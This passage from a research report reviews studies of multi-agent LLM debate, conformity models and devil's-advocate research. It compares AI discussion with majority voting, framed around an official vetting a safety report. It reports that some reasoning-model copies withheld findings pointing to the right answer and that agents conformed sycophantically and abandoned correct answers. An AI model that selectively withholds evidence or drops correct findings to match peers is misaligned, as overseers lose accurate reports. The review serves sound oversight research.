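Mansuri and colleagues compared six models with reasoning (the hidden working that many recent models produce before they answer) turned on and off. All six gained more from discussion with reasoning off, although for Gemini they could only turn it down to the lowest setting. With reasoning on, the copies switched to the majority answer both privately and publicly at least as often as with it off, and net correction was lower. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold findings that pointed to the right answer.

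The two habits could reinforce each other without any pressure to conform. A well-informed copy on the hiring panel can see five findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker. If two colleagues each reveal one more finding for the weaker candidate, that candidate leads six to five, and a copy that reasons carefully from the evidence it can see will switch to the wrong answer. The official's panel could fail in the same way if the copies that favour approval keep citing the report's strengths and nobody mentions the wiring diagram.

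The model does not account for such evidence. Its simulations matched the observed results when the initial majority was right, but they underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when private findings reached the rest of the panel. γ measures how often answers changed in each direction while disagreement was visible, but it does not isolate the effect of dissent, because GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed whether or not disagreement was visible. The threshold is therefore more useful for ranking set-ups than for predicting how often a particular panel will be right.

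### Small leanings that become a consensus

Physicists use spin models to explain how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies one to agents that choose between two options, scored +1 and −1. If m(t) is the group's average choice in round t, then

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz m(t) + h) / T] + noise.

Here λ is an agent's tendency to conform, z is the number of peers it reads, h is its own leaning and T is the sampling temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. The noise term represents chance variation, which matters more in small groups.

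Conformity dominates when λz/T rises above about 1. In a very large group this is a phase transition, an abrupt change of behaviour, while in a small group the change is more gradual. For example, suppose each copy would choose approval 55 percent of the time if left alone (h/T = 0.1), and there is no noise. If λz/T is 0.5, discussion raises support for approval to just under 60 percent, where it settles. If λz/T is 2, support rises from 55 percent to 65, 80 and then 93 percent in three rounds of discussion, although no copy has learned anything about the report.

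Okawa tested this with eleven language models on two tasks with no right answer: choosing between the symbols O and I, and deciding whether Jane or John should get a particular job. The agents saw one another's choices but no reasons. At low temperatures, even weak leanings grew into near-complete agreement, while higher temperatures suppressed the effect. In a more realistic test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano built share portfolios together. At low temperatures, they agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios heavily concentrated in American companies.

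Temperature is hard to use as a test of conformity. In the equation, T divides the agent's own leaning as well as the influence of its peers, so low temperatures make identical copies agree even if they never communicate. The growth of agreement from round to round is better evidence of conformity, but Okawa's fitted values of λ for the GPT models on the Jane-and-John task were negative, which would mean that these models moved away from their peers' choices. Okawa nevertheless uses one of them, GPT-4.1 nano, to show conformity amplifying a bias on the same task.

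Members of mixed groups have different values of λ and h, so the equation averages several response curves and the collective response is less abrupt. As Okawa varied an artificial push towards one option, groups of three copies of the same model had final average choices between −0.7 and 0.5. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2, close to what the equation predicted from the single-model groups. Mixing copies with slightly different temperatures also reduced bias in the portfolio task and in a task where agents judged chatbot answers.

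Weaker consensus is useful to the official only if a correct objection survives the discussion, which can't be tested on tasks without right answers. Okawa reported better performance from mixed temperatures on the two realistic tasks, but measured the portfolios' returns over only about five weeks. In the equation, roles can also count as different types of agent, but Okawa did not test explicit expert roles.

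### What the models predict for an agent ordered to dissent

All of these models can represent assigned dissent as an agent whose public answer never changes. The other agents don't know the dissent is assigned, so they treat it as sincere.

With such an agent, beliefs in Choi and colleagues' model are no longer a martingale. If one agent in the earlier group of five, with counts of 3 and 2, gives an assigned answer that is right with probability w, the others' expected belief after one round is (3 + 4 × 0.6 + w)/10, or 0.54 + 0.1w. This is above 0.6 only if w is above 0.6, so the assigned answer must be right more often than the agents' own. An advocate who opposes the favoured answer can't meet that condition when the favoured answer is usually right. The advocate would help on the questions the group was going to get wrong but do more harm on the rest.

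A good argument can have more influence in Estornell and Liu's model, because the model works with whole messages. In the earlier example, four approvals multiplied the odds for the wrong idea by sixteen. A bare objection that halves those odds changes little. An objection that quotes the wiring diagram might be fifty times as likely if the pumps share a circuit as if they don't, and it would outweigh all four approvals. But the agents have to recognise what the diagram implies, and a shared misconception could prevent them from doing so.

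The withholding model is the most favourable to assigned dissent. The agent ordered to dissent never hides its objection, so the others always have a reason to reconsider. Let ρ be 0.75 and r be 0.9, which gives the earlier γ of 0.6. If four agents are wrong and the dissenter is right, each of the four has about a 17 percent chance of being corrected in the first round. If the four are right and the dissenter is wrong, each has only a 2 percent chance of being misled. This difference comes entirely from the assumption that agents that reconsider usually reach the right answer. On a flaw that the underlying model can't detect, r may be well below one half, and a correct objection would rarely convince anyone.

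In Okawa's model, the result depends on how strongly the group leans. With λz/T at 2 and one of five agents permanently opposed to approval, support for approval among the other four falls from 55 percent to 43, 26 and then 11 percent, whether or not the dissenter is right. If each copy would choose approval 88 percent of the time on its own, the same dissenter has almost no effect, and support rises to 97 and then 99 percent. The equation is only a rough guide for so small a group. An order to dissent would therefore sway the group when the copies are nearly undecided, but fail when they share a strong habit, which is when the official most needs it.

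An experimenter could compare these predictions by instructing a copy to oppose the majority, both when the majority is right and when it is wrong but equally firm, and counting how many agents the copy converts. If agents only count opinions or conform, the copy should convert about as many in both cases. If reconsidering leads agents to the truth, the copy should convert many more when the majority is wrong.

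## Appointed and sincere dissenters in human groups

The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. The devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church abolished the post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects it examined the evidence more carefully because of him.

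Management researchers have since studied mostly whether an appointed critic is better than no critic, and have usually found that it is. Psychologists have compared appointed critics with sincere ones and usually found that the sincere critics are better.

### Attacking a plan and defending a rival

A devil's advocate only has to attack the favoured plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics attack the plan's assumptions and also defend a rival plan based on different assumptions. The management researcher Cosier regards this requirement as the fundamental difference between the methods. He suggests that groups may get the benefit of examining their assumptions without having to specify a rival plan.

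Under dialectical inquiry, a copy of the official's AI adviser would have to criticize the safety report and also defend another course of action, such as approving the store once the second pump has its own power supply. She could then compare two plans, which is more useful than criticism alone if the second plan is any good. Fixed-side debate is closer to dialectical inquiry than to criticism alone, because each debater has an answer to defend.

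### Appointed critics compared with none

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with consensus, in which group members talk until they reach a decision they can all accept. Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. Strategy problems like these have no known correct answer, so researchers usually measure quality by having judges rate the groups' work.

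Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to look for the reason. Groups that used either conflict method made significantly better recommendations than their members had made on average, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that the conflict methods made better use of members' abilities. Beating the average member is a modest standard, though, since a group could do so by adopting its best member's plan unchanged.

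Other experiments used the "expert" approach as their comparison, in which decision-makers work from staff experts' analyses and proposals. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received expert advice, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry as a document or on videotape, then produced strategies for a company. The official is more like these participants than like a committee member, because she too receives prepared arguments.

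Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of the early experiments. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues cite it in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) as evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry raise the quality of group decisions. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), Valacich and Schwenk summarised past research as showing that both techniques improved on the expert approach. In their own experiment, groups that used devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Groups that communicated by computer considered more alternatives than groups that met face to face, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

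Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. An experiment with 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, reversed part of the 1986 result. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though those groups took longer to make their plans. Fjermestad's 2019 review of 52 studies, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the field studies used practising managers. Fjermestad also notes that the experiments left out leadership, which was clearly part of the field studies. The official has to make the decision herself, so a result from a leaderless group of students may not apply to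 her.

Some studies found no benefit from assigned dissent. In *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, Robertson (2002) assigned 72 undergraduates to devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or unstructured consensus and found no significant differences in decision quality, conflict or commitment. But the students worked in groups of six, so the study had only twelve groups across the three methods and could have detected only a very large difference.

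Tasks with a right answer provide better evidence on whether an appointed critic improves accuracy. One such task is the hidden profile, which Mansuri and colleagues later gave to copies of language models. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human teams that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal friction (affective conflict), which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

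Copies of a model will still work together after an argument, so an office that assigns dissent to AI advisers avoids much of this problem. The official may still be less comfortable with a decision after reading a strong case against it, which is useful if the case is sound.

### Appointed critics compared with sincere ones

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and supply them with "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". But he also wrote that people should hear opposing arguments from those "who actually believe them" and defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. Mill's devil's advocate is therefore a substitute for use when no real opponent can be found, and the psychological experiments test how good a substitute it is.

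Nemeth and her colleagues published two studies in 2001 that held the arguments constant. In the first, as she recounts in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000.

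Participants then received only pre-written messages. Each participant learned that two of the others shared her view. The remaining member also agreed, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had requested a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial position than the sincere-dissent group did. Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate appears to have the opposite of its intended effect. But the comparison she reports is with sincere dissent, and a devil's advocate could be less effective than a sincere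 dissenter yet still better than no dissenter at all.

The other study asked whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew what she really thought. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the experimenters, who typed the same dissenting comments in every condition. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the advocate:

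- In the unknown version, participants did not know the advocate's real view.
- In the opposed version, they knew that she really agreed with the majority.
- In the matching version, they knew that she believed the position the experimenter had asked her to argue.

After the discussion, participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the advocates. Results did not differ significantly among the three advocate versions.

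In the matching version, the most revealing one, the advocate argued the same view as the sincere dissenter in the same words, and everyone knew that she believed it. A listener who followed Bayes' rule would treat the two women's opinions as equally good evidence, because both had formed them before anyone assigned a role. Yet the experimenter's request that she act as advocate was enough to remove the benefit of dissent. Participants seem to have reacted to the role itself, and not only to doubts about her sincerity.

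Neither study measured whether participants reached a correct decision. The official has to approve or reject a report, and one relevant fact about the wiring would help her more than a long list of original ideas.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied one-sided information search, the tendency to look for material that supports an option one already favours. In the official's case, that might mean requesting the pumps' maintenance records without opening the wiring diagram. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option, while in others one member really disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search.

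Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study escalation, in which groups persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. People first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three with similar or different preferences, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Escalation fell over a series of decisions in groups that had both real disagreement and an appointed advocate.

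This result is less damaging to devil's advocacy than the others, because the appointed critic seems to have had some added effect where people already disagreed. The role may have made it easier for the minority to speak up, though the experiment does not establish that. The result gives little reason to expect a critic to help a group whose members all agree, which is where an overseer would most want to appoint one. Less escalation is also not always better, since persisting after a loss is sometimes sensible.

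### Why both sets of results can be right

An appointed dissenter can be less effective than a sincere one and still be better than none. The management experiments compared appointed critics with expert advice, consensus or free discussion, while the psychological studies compared them with people who really disagreed. This difference explains most of the apparent contradiction between the results. Which comparison is more relevant to the official depends on her alternative to an appointed critic. If it is a single copy that recommends approval, the management experiments are more relevant. If she could consult another company's model that really would reject the report, the psychological studies are more relevant.

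The studies also measured different things. Judges in the management experiments rated the plans that groups produced, while Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions from individuals. An appointed critic could improve a plan by exposing a bad assumption without making anyone think more creatively. In discussing sincere dissent, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly note that more creative solutions are not necessarily better.

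The two 2001 studies also excluded one of the main things a critic can contribute, which is finding faults that nobody had noticed. A real devil's advocate has to search the plan for faults, but the dissenter in these studies followed a script. The studies therefore show only how people respond to an objection once someone has made it.

The management experiments have a different weakness, because devil's advocacy usually comes with a procedure that makes a group state its assumptions, hear criticism and reconsider. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that the procedure, rather than the dissent, might produce the benefit. If so, an office might do as well by asking one copy of the AI adviser to list the report's assumptions and check each of them. An experiment on AI advisers would need to include that condition to show that an assigned opponent produces the benefit.

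Sincere dissent also has drawbacks. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about strategy and concluded that such dissent harms organisations. Some of that association may run the other way, since managers have more to disagree about when their company is in trouble. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that sincere disagreement helps as much in a boardroom as it does in a laboratory.

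### What sincerity adds, and whether a model can supply it

Nemeth attributes the advantage of sincere dissenters partly to courage. A person who contradicts three colleagues risks annoying them, and they may infer that she would not do it without a good reason. Someone playing a role runs less risk, because everyone knows the role requires her to object. This explanation fits the version in which the advocate's assigned position matched her own view, because she believed her case but had still been asked to make it.

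A language model has no standing among colleagues to lose, so its disagreement shows no courage in this sense, whether or not anyone assigned it. The official may still respond differently if she knows that the prompt required an objection. She cannot judge how strong that reaction would be with software from experiments on people reading human arguments. Studies of people who read opposing AI arguments are a better guide.

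Persistence is another proposed mechanism. The majority finds it harder to dismiss a dissenter as confused when she keeps to her view round after round. Persistence cannot explain the results of the 2001 studies, because the sincere dissenter and the advocates made the same comments. It may matter more outside the laboratory, where an appointed critic can fulfil her role by raising one objection and then dropping it.

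A prompt can make an agent persist by telling it never to concede, but objecting and persisting are evidence of a problem only if the agent was free to do otherwise. Its persistence would be more informative if the prompt told it to keep objecting until another agent resolved the specific problem, provided it can recognise a good answer.

Another of Nemeth's explanations is that people engage less with someone playing a role because they cannot persuade that person to change position. Such an instruction would let the agent concede, which would give the other agents a reason to address its argument.

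The third mechanism is different information. Outside experiments, people often disagree because one of them has seen something the others have not. Nemeth's scripts removed this advantage too, so it cannot explain her results, but it may explain much of the value of sincere dissent in practice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the effect of real disagreement in a hidden profile, a task in which the relevant information is scattered among the group's members.

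Researchers asked 135 groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. One of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good points and six bad ones. In most groups, every member knew all the good points of the weaker candidates but only a few of the best candidate's. The researchers asked each student which candidate they preferred before the discussion and used the answers to form the groups, so any disagreement was sincere.

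| Members before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Groups in the second row did better than those in the first even though every member started out wrong. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the recordings suggest how it arose. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed from the start. In one unanimous group, the members stated their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without exchanging any information.

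A member who preferred the best candidate helped more, although she had no more information than anyone else. She kept the group talking about that candidate, and the others supplied the missing good points. Results did not differ significantly between groups that split two to one and groups in which each member preferred someone different.

Copies of a model can reproduce this only in part. If all the copies read the same safety report, a longer discussion cannot bring out private findings, though it could lead them to examine a page they had all read carelessly. An office could create private information by giving one copy the wiring diagrams and another the maintenance records, but someone would then have to make sure that each copy reports what it finds. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, suggests directing a human devil's advocate to disclose what she knows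 even if it contradicts the apparent consensus. It does not strongly endorse appointed advocates, however, because it describes the evidence for them as mixed.

A sincere dissenter may also argue better because she believes her case. A model might likewise argue better for the answer it would give unprompted. The human studies with fixed scripts cannot test whether sincerity improves a dissenter's arguments.

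Nemeth recommends one form of assigned dissent. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong. They must also answer questions about it. She calls this about as close to sincere dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, but she gives no measurements of its effect.

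The people who made the decision also write the memo, and Nemeth believes that writing it changes how they think. If the official asked an AI adviser for the same memo, she would have it in a minute and might learn of a fault she had missed, but she would not have spent several days looking for reasons she was wrong.

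## Discussion compared with voting at equal cost

Several copies of a model that discuss a question often answer it more accurately than one copy alone. This is weak evidence that the discussion itself helps, because the copies also produce far more text. If five copies answer the official's question and then revise their answers twice, they write 15 replies. She could instead collect 15 separate answers and take the most common one. Some chance errors would cancel out, so the vote would also tend to be more accurate than a single answer.

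To find out whether the exchange itself helps, an experimenter needs an equal-compute control, a comparison condition that spends the same amount of model output without discussion. A majority vote over separate answers is the usual choice. How many answers it should contain depends on whether the experimenter counts what the agents read as well as what they write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula that counts both. Suppose K agents reply in each of T rounds, including the first, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest replies. The discussion then uses as many tokens as

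KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. The first term counts the replies that agents write, and the second counts the replies that they read. The fraction r is the reply's share of the tokens in one separate answer, with the question and instructions making up the rest. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the discussion costs as much as 35 separate answers. Vendors usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text that it writes, so in money the fair number is somewhere between 15 and 35.

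The costs of discussion and voting need not match exactly. If a cheaper vote does as well as a discussion, the discussion was not worth its extra cost on that test. But if the discussion does better, the extra spending might explain the difference.

Many reported gains disappear under this comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including discussions and some other arrangements. In the comparisons that reported both a single answer and a vote, the systems beat the single answer 123 times, but the vote did at least as well as the system in 53 of those cases. On average, the systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower than votes and other matched alternatives. However, the nine studies are not a random sample, and six were sceptical audits.

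### Voting on the first answers

Choi and colleagues, whose martingale theorem predicts that discussion adds nothing on average, ran one of the most direct comparisons. They used seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, common-sense questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and judging chatbot replies. Five copies of a small model answered each question. The researchers took a majority vote of those first answers, then let the copies discuss the question and took a second vote.

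| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote without discussion used only answers that the discussion also needed, so it took much less computation, yet it scored higher. More rounds of discussion made the results worse. With Qwen, the group was less accurate than one agent after three or five rounds.

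Qwen's two-round discussion trailed the vote only because of the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99 percent and the discussion 76 percent. Over the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2 percent and the discussion 73.4 percent. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is left out. So a short discussion did little harm on most tasks, but the official could have done at least as well with the first five answers.

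Choi and colleagues also tried two ways of connecting the agents that use less compute. When each agent read only some of the others, the results were similar. When a central agent merged everyone's replies in each round, both models scored lower on average than a single agent. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and discussion nearly tied on the two benchmarks they tried. On grade-school mathematics, voting scored 94.3 percent and the best discussion scored 94.0 percent.

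Those agents all had the same prompt, but in a further test the Qwen agents received different personas. For grade-school mathematics, the group included a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Voting scored 93.7 percent, while discussion scored 80.3 percent when every agent read all the others and 89.0 percent when each read only some of them. For professional medicine, the group included a doctor and a psychologist. Discussion scored 84.2 percent and voting 82.4 percent, a lead of five questions out of 272, but discussion cost more. The medical personas also raised the voting score from 79.4 to 82.4 percent, so part of their benefit did not depend on discussion.

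The "oracle" variant described earlier, which uses the answer key to lock in right answers, helped much more. After five rounds, the Qwen agents averaged 83 percent under this rule, compared with 71 percent in ordinary discussion and 77 percent for the vote. Agents evidently reach many right answers during discussion and then give them up. On arithmetic, however, the oracle variant still scored lower than the vote, at 94 percent compared with 99 percent.

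Choi and colleagues used the majority's answer as a practical substitute for the answer key. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both versions averaged higher than ordinary discussion, but neither got above about 76 percent, so stopping at the first vote would have taken less computation and scored slightly higher.

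The official can sometimes do part of the oracle's work herself by checking a copy's finding and keeping it, regardless of what the copies later conclude. To do this, she has to read their first answers as well as their last.

### Ten agents that revise alone

Discussion may help partly by giving agents a chance to reconsider, which a vote on first answers leaves out. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, therefore gave their control group the same chance. Ten copies of a model answered a question and revised their answers in two further rounds. In the discussion condition, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine before revising. In the control condition, called self-correction, each saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each read reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote decided the final answer in all three conditions.

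The researchers tested three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B) on difficult multiple-choice questions and on GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. Self-correction scored higher than discussion in all six combinations of model and question set, and in four of them either self-correction or the best control led by a statistically significant margin. Qwen scored 66.7 percent on the multiple-choice questions with self-correction and 60.7 percent with discussion. On the mathematics problems, it scored higher after reading about unrelated problems (63.2 percent) than after reading other agents' work on the problem it had to solve (58.8 percent).

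Discussion also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens as self-correction, up to 28,631 per problem. Nearly all of Qwen's extra tokens were text that its agents read. On the mathematics problems, they wrote 2,428 tokens per problem in discussion and 2,336 in self-correction, so self-correction is a nearly equal-compute control when compute is measured by output.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three routes by which discussion fails:

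- In sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the answer that was most common among their peers. The highest rate was 85.5 percent, for Qwen on the multiple-choice questions.
- In contextual fragility, agents abandon a right answer after reading their peers' reasoning. The highest rate was 70.0 percent, for Ministral on the mathematics problems.
- In consensus collapse, at least one agent has the right answer but the vote selects a wrong one. This happened on at most 32.3 percent of problems, again for Ministral on mathematics.

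These maximum rates need careful interpretation because the conformity rate includes agents that adopted a correct answer, and because the Qwen agents often agreed without any contact. After revising alone, an average of 81.7 percent of them gave the group's most common answer.

Both of Ministral's extreme figures come from a test that limited each reply to 350 tokens. Under the same limit, 82.2 percent of its answers to the multiple-choice questions were invalid. The researchers raised the limit for that benchmark but kept it for mathematics. In the other five combinations, the highest rate of abandoning a right answer was 21.4 percent, and the highest rate of consensus collapse was 24.3 percent.

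Consensus collapse, in which the vote misses a right answer that some agent gave, also happens without discussion. Among Qwen agents on the mathematics problems, it occurred on 9.3 percent of problems after self-correction and 5.7 percent after discussion. But discussion more often left no agent with the right answer. At least one agent finished with the right answer on 64.5 percent of problems after discussion, compared with 70.3 percent after self-correction. This second loss is more serious for an overseer who can recognise a good answer, because she has no right answer to choose.

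### Adding a weaker agent

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups that mixed models of different ability. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of their three models, followed by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They formed ten groups of three agents and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. As in Choi and colleagues' study, the voting control used less compute than the discussion. Accuracy fell after discussion in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions.

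On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the accuracy of three Llama agents fell from 61.6 to 57.8 percent when they discussed the questions. When a weaker Mistral agent replaced one of them, the group's accuracy was 51.8 percent in the vote before discussion and 43.6 percent afterward, a drop about twice as large. A group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent lost only 0.4 to 2.2 points on the three benchmarks, which is within the margin of error.

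Discussion improved some mixed groups. A group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8 to 63.4 percent on MMLU. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent, so the official would have done far better to ask only the strongest model. Discussion recovered a small part of the accuracy she would have lost by giving two weaker models a vote.

### Results in favour of discussion

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that discussion improved accuracy on reasoning and factual questions, and much of the later research built on those gains. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) says that the 2023 study did not control for compute. The 2023 results show that a discussion can beat a single answer from the models of the time, but not how much of the gain came from the extra answers.

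Stronger-looking support comes from *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 2,600 short stories about social etiquette in 75 countries. Given a story and the relevant local norm, a model had to decide whether the behaviour followed the norm, violated it or did neither. The researchers formed 21 pairs from seven small models. The two models in a pair answered separately, commented on each other's answers and then gave final answers. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the final verdicts were more accurate than those reached by self-reflection, in which one model reviews its own answer.

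However, a third and much larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided the answer when a pair still disagreed. This judge alone was right 79.2 percent of the time, while the verdicts averaged 76.3 percent and exceeded 79.2 percent for only two pairs. Before the judge's decision, the answers of both small models beat self-reflection in only nine of the 21 pairs.

The exchange probably helped, since both models in a pair were right on 29.5 percent of stories before it and 63.7 percent after it. But the main comparisons include no voting control. A fair control would have the two models answer several times without communicating and the same judge settle their disagreements. The pairs also combined different models, so the result is weak evidence about discussion between copies of one model.

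Hu and colleagues did include a vote in their own experiment. They gave a three-answer vote and a two-agent discussion the same ceiling of 960 generated tokens per question. Discussion won in two of four cases:

| Model and benchmark | Vote of three | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multi-step factual questions | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, multi-step factual questions | 49.0% | 47.0% |
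| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school mathematics | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, grade-school mathematics | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Neither win for discussion is secure. On the factual questions, discussion and voting had the same token allowance, but the median discussion used between 422 and 518 tokens and the median vote between 26 and 117. In Ministral's mathematics test, a single answer at a temperature of zero scored 90.7 percent, which shows that something had gone wrong with the vote.

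The experiment bears on the official's main worry, that every copy makes the same mistake. On 127 of the factual questions, Llama's three separate answers all agreed, and they were wrong nearly half the time. Discussion corrected the answer to 17 of those questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 18 others. On the 74 questions where all three answers differed, it corrected 16 and made two wrong. So discussion can overturn a shared error, but when the copies agreed, it overturned right answers about as often.

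Zhao and colleagues report the best result for discussion at a matched budget. They compared a vote over 20 separate answers with a vote among four agents after three rounds of discussion. Averaged over eight sets of questions, discussion scored 74.8 percent and the vote over separate answers 71.6 percent with Qwen3-4B. With OLMo-3-7B, another small model, discussion scored 60.1 percent and the vote over separate answers 58.2 percent.

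Most of Qwen's lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 percent. Over the other seven sets, the average lead is 0.8 points. Each method was also run only once, and the budget was equal only by one way of counting. The four agents had written 16 replies by the end of the third round, four fewer than the vote used, but they had also read one another's replies. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a fair vote would need more than 20 answers whenever r is above one ninth. The result is a good reason to doubt that voting always wins, but it is weak evidence that discussion would do better on a safety report.

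Two other studies with equal-compute controls found no advantage for discussion over voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared 23 models and found that the gains over one agent disappeared when the comparison was with a vote over nine answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting did at least as well as discussion when both generated the same number of tokens.

Discussion can also be compared with a single agent that reasons for longer, but the evidence conflicts. In *Think More or Read More?*, discussion beat a single agent with room for a much longer chain of reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna, however, found that a single agent with ten times the usual output allowance did about as well as their ten-agent discussion, or better. The question matters more as reasoning models spread.

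### What the benchmarks leave out

Answers to a benchmark question can be put to a vote because the question has one right answer. The official could put "approve or reject" to a vote, but she can't take a majority of five lists of faults. If only one of five copies notices the shared circuit, the others outvote it, even though one valid finding of that kind is enough to reject the report. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing discussion with a different method, in which one more agent reads all the separate answers and combines them. Choi and colleagues' only open-ended test, on summaries of news articles, didn't include this comparison. The quality of the summaries barely changed from round to round.

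Most of these benchmarks also give every agent the same information, unlike a hidden profile. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a hidden profile by dividing the evidence for a four-way choice among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Discussion led to the right choice 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a vote over 30 answers based on the same partial evidence. But guessing would have scored 25 percent. A single copy with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent, so an official who can give one copy the whole file has no reason to divide it.

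The models tested also limit these findings. Most have between three and nine billion parameters, and all are far weaker than the systems an office would consult in late 2026. More capable models could change the result in either direction. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newer Qwen model gained from discussion, while an older one had not. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna tried a 32-billion-parameter model, its agents adopted the most common answer 95.4 percent of the time, more often than those of any smaller model.

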